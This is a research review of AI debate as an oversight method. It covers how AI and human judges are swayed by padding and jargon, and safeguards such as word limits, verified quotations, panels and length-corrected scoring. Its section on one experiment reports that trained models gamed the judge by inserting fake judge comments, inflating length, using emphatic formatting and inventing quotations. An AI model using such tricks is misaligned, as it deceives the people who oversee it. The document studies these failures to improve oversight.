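Debate changes what training rewards, because a trick that works on the judge also gives the opponent something to attack. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain in judges' accuracy, which earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge exceeded a certain level of ability, which fits the threshold Irving and Askell suspected.

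The Google DeepMind experiment gives the most direct evidence on training. One model answered mathematics problems as a solver and attacked the answers as a critic. A weaker model judged whether the solver was right. For comparison, the researchers trained a solver with the same judge but no critic.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. It learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments pretending to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained such comments. With a critic, the solver did not develop the same tricks. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak for much longer.

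But in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. Nearly two thirds of the solver's answers were correct at the start of training, so the critic was probably persuading the judge to reject many correct answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped this, though at the 150-word limit the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and occasionally still dominated. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations.

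An opponent can therefore discourage one side's tricks while learning different ones itself. The result may also depend on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Soumik found that a related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably preferred longer answers, but the newest judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding. If the judge penalises padding, the weight on length in the reward equation becomes negative, and training should favour shorter speeches.

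The experiment also gives some reason for optimism about honesty. The researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers, but the solvers learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think answering correctly was the easier way to win. That may not hold for questions the model can't solve.

### Whether debaters pad more when they are wrong

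Padding on both sides may cancel out, so the greater danger is that debaters pad more when they defend the wrong answer. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether trained debaters do this, with either length or jargon.

A debater with the right answer can often use its space for evidence, while an opponent with little evidence may gain more from sounding expert. But it isn't clear that AI debaters argue worse for a side they don't believe. Carro and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, yet their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher in quality in pairwise comparisons. The questions had no agreed right answers, and neither result shows whether debaters make up for a weak case with padding or jargon.

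A language model can also pad its arguments with almost no effort. If the judge rewards padding on both sides, a debater has little reason to pad only when it is defending a wrong answer. When one model argues both sides, a habit it learns on one may carry over to the other.

Word limits have made the question hard to study. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave both debaters the same word limit and instructed them to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric". Transcripts like these could still show whether the debater with the wrong answer uses more technical language, but they can show little about how much it would write without a limit.

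Wen and colleagues came closest when they measured how readable the wrong programs were. Wrong programs written after training had a more tangled structure than those written before. That comparison can't show whether the model wrote obscurely only when it was wrong, because correct programs may have changed in the same way.

The Google DeepMind setup could be a better test, because its critic attacked both right and wrong solutions. Judges could learn to treat a long critique as a warning sign if a critic without a word limit wrote more when it had no real error to point out, but length wouldn't help them decide whether to believe the critic if it wrote just as much when it had found one.

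## Safeguards in the design of debates and judging tasks

Whoever runs a debate can decide how much each side may write, what the judge reads, who judges and which verdicts the judge may give. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on judges, but the evidence for others comes from psychology experiments that did not involve debate.

| Safeguard | Problem it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
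| Equal word limits | Length, extra reasons | Partly direct: AI judges favoured longer arguments |
| Restating claims in plain words | Length, jargon | Indirect: AI systems deciding complaints |
| Verified quotations | Invented evidence | Direct, with AI judges |
| Judging one disputed step | Arguments too long to check | Partly direct, with AI judges |
| Judges who know the subject | Jargon, false claims | Mostly inferred from psychology |
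| Time, incentives, accountability | Careless reading | Mostly inferred from psychology |
| Warnings | Trust in length and jargon | Direct with AI judges, inferred for people |
| Panels | Individual mistakes | Direct, with people and AI judges |
| Undecided verdicts | Arguments nobody can settle | Partly direct: dropping unsure verdicts |
| Machine-checked proof | False steps in long arguments | Does not depend on a judge |

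### Equal word limits

A word limit stops a debater from winning by writing more, but it also limits how many reasons the debater can give. Khan and colleagues adopted strict limits because they couldn't tell whether a new method had improved their debaters' arguments or only lengthened them. In a tournament between debaters writing about 100, 200 or 300 words, the AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, favoured the longer arguments. The team then asked for 100 words and rejected any argument outside 70 to 150 words. Word limits may matter less with newer AI judges, since several penalise padding.

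Human judges coped well with longer arguments when both sides had the same space. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Accuracy after debates stayed between 86% and 92% in this and their other main experiments. In a survey of 16 of the judges, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. Word limits may therefore help more by keeping the two sides equal than by keeping arguments short. These human experiments did not measure the benefit of equal length, which would require giving the sides different amounts of space, such as 100 words and 300.

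Equal length limits can still favour the debater defending the wrong answer. "Reheating kills the bacteria" takes four words, while explaining that the bacteria leave a toxin that heat does not destroy takes several times as many. Debaters can also switch from length to another surface feature, as the critic in the Google DeepMind experiment did.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that when an AI judge compares two finished answers, the longer one be cut to 120% of the shorter one's length. If the shorter answer has 50 words, the judge sees only the first 60 words of the longer one and may miss a decisive reason that comes later. In a debate, a debater with a weak case would also benefit from writing very little, because the rule would then shorten the opponent's case too.

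### Restating each side as a list of claims

Word limits do nothing about jargon. A neutral AI system could rewrite each side's case as a few numbered claims in plain words, so that the judge compares only the claims. Suppose a debater defends eating the leftover rice like this:

> Storage of the cooked cereal matrix at ambient temperature permits a degree of microbial proliferation. Subsequent thermal treatment to a core temperature of 75 °C nevertheless achieves comprehensive inactivation of the vegetative population, a phenomenon extensively characterised in the food-safety literature. As the hazard profile of the product is a function of its viable microbial load, the reheated product presents no residual toxicological risk.

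In plain words, the argument makes three claims:

1. Bacteria grow in cooked rice left out overnight.
2. Heating the rice to 75 °C kills them.
3. Once the bacteria are dead, nothing harmful is left.

The conclusion depends on claim 3, which the debater gives no reason to believe. This is hard to notice in the original wording because the phrase about the "hazard profile" sounds like a definition. A judge who has never heard of the toxin can now see that the claim is unsupported. If the opponent says that dead bacteria can leave a toxin behind, the judge also knows which claim this disputes.

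The closest test is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which used AI systems that decide how a financial company should resolve a customer's complaint. Language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles to suggest writers of different ages, regions, education levels and social positions. Complaints written in styles that suggested an older, college-educated or better-off writer received slightly more generous remedies.

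Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the complaints in one plain, polite style before deciding them. This reduced its education gap by 94% and its gap by social position by 87%, while it remained about as sensitive to changes in the facts. But the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another decision model, Jev. The original gaps were also tiny, at most half a percentage point in how often a complaint won money, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting would remove a shift as large as the 8.6 points Liu and colleagues found. The rewriting also didn't make decisions about individual complaints more stable.

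A summariser can introduce its own errors. When two AI auditors compared original complaints with rewrites, one flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%. If restating each side of a debate carried the same risk, and errors on the two sides were independent, about 6.5% to 22% of debates would contain at least one such change. A small change in wording can make the honest debater seem to be making a false claim, for example if "reheating does not destroy the toxin" becomes "reheating does not kill the bacteria". The summariser could also merge claims 2 and 3 above into "reheating makes the rice safe", which would hide the gap again.

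Debaters could check their own lists for errors and their opponent's for missing claims. A numbered list would still show which side has more claims, so a debater could pad it with weak reasons unless the rules also limited the number of claims. Some true answers also need a longer argument than a short list allows. If a conclusion needs 200 steps, a judge who sees only a three-line version has to accept most of them unseen.

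### Quotations the judge can trust

In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program marked a quotation as verified only if its exact words appeared in the story, ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues instructed their AI judges not to trust unverified quotations, including any that a debater had only put in quotation marks.

Khan and colleagues tested the value of these quotations with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was less accurate when debaters could argue without the quotation system than when they could both argue and quote, and it was much more accurate when they could only quote. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers still allowed both arguments and quotations, because people find debates made only of quotations hard to read.

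Genuine quotations are not enough to keep judges from being misled when there is no opponent. Michael and colleagues found that consultants' text contained more quoted evidence than debaters' text, yet judges were less accurate after consultancies. A dishonest consultant can quote the helpful passages and leave out the rest. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges' failure to draw out the missing evidence contributed to 74% of wrong verdicts after consultancies. After debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages, which contributed to 67% of wrong verdicts. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

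An exact quotation can also reverse its source's meaning. If a food-safety guide warns readers not to assume that "reheating makes the rice safe", a debater could quote only those last five words and pass the check. An opponent would have to supply the start of the sentence. The check can't establish that the source is right or that the passage is relevant. When an AI system's knowledge comes from its training rather than a particular document, there may be nothing to quote.

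### Judging one disputed step

A judge can decide only the point on which the debaters still disagree, instead of weighing two whole cases. Irving and colleagues meant debate to work this way, and the OpenAI team used this method in their physics debates. It helps most when arguments are too long to check, and it gives debaters less room for padding.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a cooperative method on 620 expert-level questions where two AI advisers disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each adviser had to keep defending its first answer. In the cooperative condition, the advisers looked for the premise behind their disagreement (the crux) and could change their answers. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with the cooperative method and 49.2% with debate.

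But the judges seldom had a disputed step to decide, because the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, including the wrong ones. The experiment therefore mostly measured how often the advisers persuaded each other of the right answer. Taking the first answer of the more accurate adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly more often than the cooperative method. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that the advisers were honest. Two dishonest advisers could mislead the judge by agreeing on a wrong answer.

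Real opponents may choose to dispute the wrong step. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, warns that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. A dishonest debater might concede nine points and dispute the tenth because people usually get that kind of question wrong. Cross-examination and prover-estimator debate address two other weaknesses of this approach, vague wording and flaws that nobody can locate.

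### Choosing and preparing judges

In experiments on irrelevant neuroscience, people who knew the subject were less impressed by it. Applying this to debates is an inference, but there is some evidence from legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes an assistant that checks court cases against fixed legal requirements and cites the documents behind its recommendations. On requirements that took a lot of searching, expert users made up to 62% fewer errors and saved up to 34% of their time compared with working unaided. The checklist, citations and AI advice were tested together, so it isn't clear which helped most, and the assistant was not set up to mislead users.

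Some judges are better than others at judging debates. The two best judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right on all 36 of the human debates they judged, although picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates how reliable they are. Khan and colleagues selected judges without using the correct answers, which nobody would have in real oversight. They trained 30 people and kept the 21 who did best on agreement with other judges and on the quality of their explanations. This is a sensible way to remove careless judges, but if most judges prefer padded arguments, selecting for agreement will keep the ones who share that preference.

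There is little direct evidence on whether giving judges more time or paying them for accuracy protects them from being misled. Liu and colleagues gave their judges a practice round with feedback, made them spend a minimum time on each speech, and paid them $4.50 plus a $0.50 bonus for naming the right culprit. Verdicts still shifted towards the altered side. The experiment had no comparison group without these measures, so it can't show whether they reduced the shift.

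More time helps only if the judge can use it. If a 200-step argument has one false step, a judge who checks ten steps instead of five raises the chance of inspecting it only from 2.5% to 5%. UK AISI notes that the best strategy is to decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly, which leaves more time for those in between. It lists as an open question whether people do this when judging AI systems.

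Accountability means that judges expect to explain or defend their verdicts. None of the debate experiments here compared judges who expected this with judges who did not. The nearest evidence is that students in Chaiken's study who expected to discuss the topic later were at least as responsive to extra reasons as the others, so accountability may not weaken the influence of a long list. It could even strengthen that influence, because the side with more reasons gives the judge more to repeat when defending the verdict.

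Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They took the idea from proposals for courtroom judges and did not test it. Such a checklist could direct judges' attention to the missing support for claim 3 in the rice argument. But if judges award points for each item, it could reward quantity in the same way as the checklists used in training.

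The evidence on warnings about length and jargon has a similar gap. Liu and colleagues did not test a warning in their debates, though they cite earlier work in which generic warnings did not sufficiently protect people from persuasive AI text. Judges may also fail to recognise padding or jargon, as most did in the detective debates.

The warnings that Cai and colleagues tried on AI judges either did little or mainly made the judges stricter. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests telling AI judges to penalise unnecessary length, but this could make verdicts worse with the newest models, which often penalise padding too much already. Soumik warns that a correction tuned to one company's models may not work on another's.

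### Panels of judges

A panel can correct mistakes that its members make independently. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of seven 71%. But if a padded argument lowers each judge's chance of being right to 40%, a majority vote of three is right only 35% of the time and a majority vote of seven only 29%. Voudouris similarly says that juries help when jurors' errors are fairly unrelated, but can amplify a bias that jurors share.

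Khan and colleagues found that pooling up to six human verdicts on the same question, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether pooling corrected the judges' own mistakes or made up for honest debaters who had argued badly. With an AI judge, taking the majority of three verdicts from the same model removed about 19% of the errors after debates but did not help after consultancies.

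In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, majority votes by groups of human judges were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from the debate, because individual judges in the same sample were right 61% of the time after the debate. Voting added one to four percentage points, which could be chance with only about 72 groups. Letting the judges discuss the debate for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy.

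AI judges make many of the same mistakes, which limits what a panel of them can do. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-member panels that its five best judges could form. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The paper expresses the problem in a formula. If K judges each have an error rate ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the variance of the panel's error is:

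ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With three judges, the variance is a third of a single judge's if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but only 13% lower if ρ = 0.8.

Discussion among AI judges may work better when the panel includes different models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when they included different models, but lowered it slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, when all seven judges were copies of one model. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, which may explain part of the difference.

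Requiring panels of three copies of the same model to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed sides about ten times as often as those in the majority. The researchers had instructed these judges to hold particular beliefs, so ordinary AI judges might behave differently.

### Leaving a debate undecided

A judge who can't tell which side is right may decide based on an irrelevant feature, so it could be better to let judges withhold a verdict. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which human judges were at least 75% confident, accuracy rose to 94%. But this excluded 35% of the questions, and about 77% of the excluded verdicts must have been correct. Filtering by confidence worked less well in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, where only 28% of verdicts had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and a quarter of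 those were still wrong.

AI judges' confidence is a poor guide to when they should abstain. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in verdicts that it reversed when Khan and colleagues swapped the positions of the answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends judging every pair in both orders and, if the verdict changes, declaring a tie or asking a person to decide. This catches a bias towards the first or second answer, but not a bias towards length, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

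If debaters are trained on the results, the scoring of draws also matters. Suppose a draw counts as half a win, and a debater with the wrong answer would win only 12% of the time with a clear argument. That debater would do much better by making the debate too confusing to settle. Counting a draw as a loss for whoever makes the long argument removes this incentive, but an honest debater who needs a long argument also loses. This tradeoff is part of the design of prover-estimator debate.

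### Machine-checked proof

A computer can check every step of some arguments. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, someone writes the statement and its proof in formal notation, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. Padding and a confident tone do not affect the result, and a working proof checker will find a single false step however long the argument is. Machine checking therefore suits the long, fragile chains of reasoning that debate handles badly.

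AI systems now produce such proofs for major open problems. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version was ready the next day, and OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, November 2026) reports that an AI system disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. That proof also passed Lean's check.

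People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a programmer represents an account balance as a natural number and proves that a payment system never lets it go below zero. The proof is correct and easy, because no natural number is below zero, but the real system might still pay out £5 from an account that holds £3. A proof can also pass without guaranteeing anything if the statement begins "for every valid input" and the definition of "valid" accidentally rules out every input.

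The guarantee a software proof provides can depend heavily on its exact statement. The developers of the seL4 operating system kernel spent about 20 person-years proving that its code meets its specification, but their original proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

Suppose a proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Someone might shorten this to "the library is verified", and a listener might take that to mean the library is safe. But the proof does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or faults other than memory errors. It also covers only the test programs, so someone has to judge whether they represent how people will really use the library. Calling a claim "verified" can make it seem rigorous even when it is broader than the one the computer checked.

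Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, though the definitions behind it can be long. Debate could help judges check the statement, because an opponent can point out a missing condition without finding a flaw in the proof. Many questions depend on facts that no proof can supply. A formal proof that reheated rice is safe would have to assume something about the toxin, and someone would have to test that assumption in a laboratory.

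## Measuring and correcting the effect on verdicts

Some AI judges reward padding and others penalise it, so a safeguard that helps one group of judges may harm another. Anyone who relies on a group of judges needs to test that group, and to repeat the test after changing the instructions or the model. The test has to measure how far a surface feature sways the judges and, separately, whether it makes them less accurate.

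### Designing an audit

The organisers need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. The rice question would do for people who have never heard of the toxin. For each question, the organisers write a plain case for the right answer and another for the wrong one, then a padded version of each that makes exactly the same claims. Someone else should list the claims in both versions and compare the lists, because a writer can easily slip in an extra reason while adding words.

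Each judge reads one randomly chosen version of the debate, in which neither side is padded, only the correct side is, only the incorrect side is, or both are. Half of the judges see the speeches in the opposite order, so that an advantage from speaking first isn't mistaken for an effect of padding. The version with both sides padded tests whether the advantages of padding cancel out.

The table gives invented results for two groups of judges.

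| Version | Group 1 correct | Group 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side padded | 60% | 60% |
| Only the right side padded | 69% | 62% |
| Only the wrong side padded | 51% | 44% |

The shift, half the gap between the last two rows, is 9 points in both groups. But when the right and wrong sides pad equally often, Group 1 is still correct 60% of the time on average, while Group 2 falls to 53%. In Group 2, padding helps the wrong side by 16 points and the right side by only 2, which could happen if padding made flaws harder to see. An audit that padded only the wrong answers would show a loss of accuracy in both groups, but not whether padding had only shifted verdicts toward the padded side or had also made judges less accurate on average.

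### Estimating the shift

Liu and colleagues estimated the shift in their detective debates with a logistic model:

log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

X is +1 if side A has the altered speeches, −1 if side B has them and 0 if neither does. The constant α measures how far judges lean towards side A anyway, and β measures the pull of the alteration. To turn this into percentage points, let σ be the function that converts log-odds into a probability:

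shift = ½ × [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. With these values, the model predicts that 69.3% of judges choose side A when it has the alteration and 52.0% when side B has it. The 8.6-point shift is half of that gap.

The model assumes that an alteration raises a side's log-odds of being chosen by the same amount for either side. On that assumption, we would expect 61.0% of the judges of plain debates to choose side A, but 70.8% did. Chance could explain the difference, so the data neither confirm the assumption nor rule it out.

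This model leaves out which side is right. An auditor who knows the answers can add a term γT, where T is +1 if side A is right and −1 if side B is. The coefficient γ then measures how closely verdicts follow the truth, and the auditor can estimate it separately for plain and altered debates. In the invented example, γ stays at about 0.4 in Group 1 when one side pads, but drops from 0.4 to 0.1 in Group 2. Both groups have a β of about 0.37, so they would look equally vulnerable to an auditor who measured only the shift.

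### How many judges an audit needs

Suppose a feature raises a side's share of verdicts from 50% to 58.6%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of judges needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

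| Comparison | Side A's share of verdicts | Judges per group | Judges in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on side A, or on neither side | 58.6% and 50% | about 520 | about 1,040 |
| Feature on side A, or on side B | 58.6% and 41.4% | about 130 | about 260 |

Moving a feature such as padding from one side to the other doubles the gap between the groups, compared with adding it to an unaltered version, so detecting its influence takes only about a quarter as many judges. The unaltered version is still worth including, because without it the auditor can't tell whether padding lowers accuracy overall.

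Liu and colleagues planned for 80 judges per alteration, 40 for each side, and had 72 to 76 after exclusions. With 40 on each side, a real shift of 8.6 points would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time, and the shift would have to be about 15 points to reach it 80% of the time. Even if all four alterations really moved verdicts by 8.6 points, all four tests would be non-significant about one time in five. The four non-significant results are therefore no reason to think that length or jargon has no effect.

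Ranking the features is harder still. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity and 7.2 for jargon, each with a standard error of more than 5 points. If those were the true shifts, an experiment would need about 2,500 judges for each feature to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them. A researcher with a few hundred judges would do better to study one feature.

These calculations treat debates as interchangeable, but padding may work on some questions and not others. Suppose the true shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. An audit with four questions would have a standard error of 5 points from the choice of questions alone, however many judges took part. With 50 questions, this falls to 1.4 points. After the first few hundred judges, money is often better spent on writing more questions.

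AI judges are easier to audit than human judges because the same model can judge every version of a debate without remembering the others. Soumik tested different instructions for AI judges on the same 400 pairs of answers and could detect changes of about 4 to 5 percentage points in how often the judges agreed with people. With a separate sample of 400 pairs for each set of instructions, a change would have to be about 9 points to be detected.

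### Correcting verdicts that already exist

Often the verdicts have already been collected, and nobody wrote matched versions. A statistician can then fit a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the difference in length between the two answers and other information about them, and calculate its prediction when that difference is zero.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an AI judge compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a baseline model. Their regression had three parts:

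log-odds of winning = gap between models + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + effect of the instruction

The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last part accounts for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on an instruction, its answer is one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.4. The log-odds of winning are 0.41, of which length accounts for 0.30. Removing the effect of length leaves 0.10, or a win rate of about 53%.

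The uncorrected benchmark was easy to manipulate. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected ranking also agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes (a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94).

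But developers who know about a correction can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. A debater could similarly say almost nothing on questions it expected to lose.

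Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction in August 2024. Its users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a regression with the same equation as the reward models described earlier turns the votes into scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms to this regression for length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520.

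Length had the largest effect of these features. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, still includes style features in its scoring, according to its *FAQ*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections in May 2026. After Arena began inserting comparisons into ordinary chats, it found that users favoured the model on the left, and that models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. The regression now has a term for each effect.

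The same correction does not suit every task. In August 2025, Arena went back to uncorrected scores as the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected those votes differently. AI judges also differ. Some favour longer answers, but φ could be negative for judges that penalise padding, as did the five models from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Applying a correction estimated on a judge that favours length would make those judges' bias worse. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that relies on what users do, such as downloading a file or having to try again, as well as on which answer they prefer.

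### When the longer answer is better

A regression on existing verdicts can't separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its quality. If right answers are usually longer because they have more to explain, as with the toxin in the rice, correcting for length will also remove some of the advantage they had from being better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this limitation and call for randomised trials. They give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

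Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, show how large the problem can be. They gave GPT-4 three instructions about how to write and compared its win rates as judged by people, by an AI judge, and by the same AI judge with length control.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
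| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The correction moved the AI judge's verdicts further from people's in all three cases. Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers win because they contain more information. They also found that length alone did not help, since answers lost more often when they were pasted three times or filled with unrelated details.

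The table shows that the length-controlled figure is a poor estimate of how often people would prefer an answer as written. The correction may still be right, because people may also prefer long answers for bad reasons, and a correction meant to remove that preference should disagree with them. The table is also consistent with the better match to Chatbot Arena that Dubois and colleagues found, because a correction can rank models more accurately while getting their win rates wrong.

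Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead. They had GPT-4 write references in five bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and the win rates from the AI judge then came within about one point of those from human judges. But a 20-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word reference, because both fall in the same band. Forcing a reference to 900 words may also make it worse, which would make the tested answer look better. GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers, so the close match may not hold for other models.

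An experiment can answer the objection more directly by controlling what the extra words contain. Soumik's test used both padded and cut answers, so the longer answer was sometimes no better and sometimes more complete.

The method also has limits. Soumik used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the padding, which may not resemble what a person, let alone a debater trained to win, would write. Cutting an answer to 40% of its length leaves an obvious gap, so a judge could pass that test and still not notice that one decisive sentence is missing. Someone also has to decide which additions are real improvements. This is easy when the addition is a fact that settles the question, but careful people may disagree about an example or a caveat.

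Adjusting verdicts for length solves only part of the problem, even with a perfect estimate of the length effect. It can show which of two models is better on average, or reverse a close verdict that length decided. But if padding made the judge miss a flaw, the verdict doesn't reflect that flaw, and no adjustment can recover the missing information.

### Measuring judgement claim by claim

Researchers can learn little about where a judge went wrong from a single verdict per debate. One proposal is to have judges rate how likely each claim is to be true, and how confident they are in that rating, before they pick a winner. Each claim then counts as a separate trial, and the judge's hit and false-alarm rates across claims give a d′, a measure of how well the judge distinguishes true claims from false ones.

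The confidence ratings can also be used to calculate meta-d′, which measures how well the judge's confidence separates their correct ratings from their mistakes. It uses the same units as d′, and the two would be equal if confidence reflected all the information behind the ratings, so researchers divide meta-d′ by d′. A judge with a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.4, which suggests that the judge often feels as sure when wrong as when right. In the proposal, a ratio of about 0.8 counts as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. Giving extra weight to confident verdicts would help little with judges whose ratio is low.

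Comparing judges' ratings of each claim with their verdicts could show how padding works. If judges believe a false claim more often when it is padded, the padding has affected their view of the facts. If they rate the claim the same but still choose the padded side more often, the padding has affected how they combine the claims. The second result would resemble that of the least informed students in the experiment by Wood and colleagues, who rated the strong arguments as more valid but were no more persuaded by them. The two problems need different remedies, since restating the claims in plain words might help with the first but would do less for a judge who already understands each claim.

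One debate yields too few ratings to assess a judge. If a judge accepts seven of ten true claims and three of ten false ones, d′ is about 1.0, with a margin of error of about 1.2. Researchers would have to pool ratings from many judges or have each judge rate many debates, and their analysis would have to account for dependence between claims in the same debate.

They would also need to know which claims are true, which is harder than knowing the right answer to the question. Many bad arguments rest on claims that are true but irrelevant, like the lid on the pot of rice, so judges would have to rate relevance as well. An obfuscated argument with one false claim among 200 would provide only that one claim for calculating a false-alarm rate.

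Asking for the ratings may change the verdict, because a judge who has to rate every claim will probably read more carefully. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group that reads the same debates and only picks a winner. No published debate experiment seems to have used this method.
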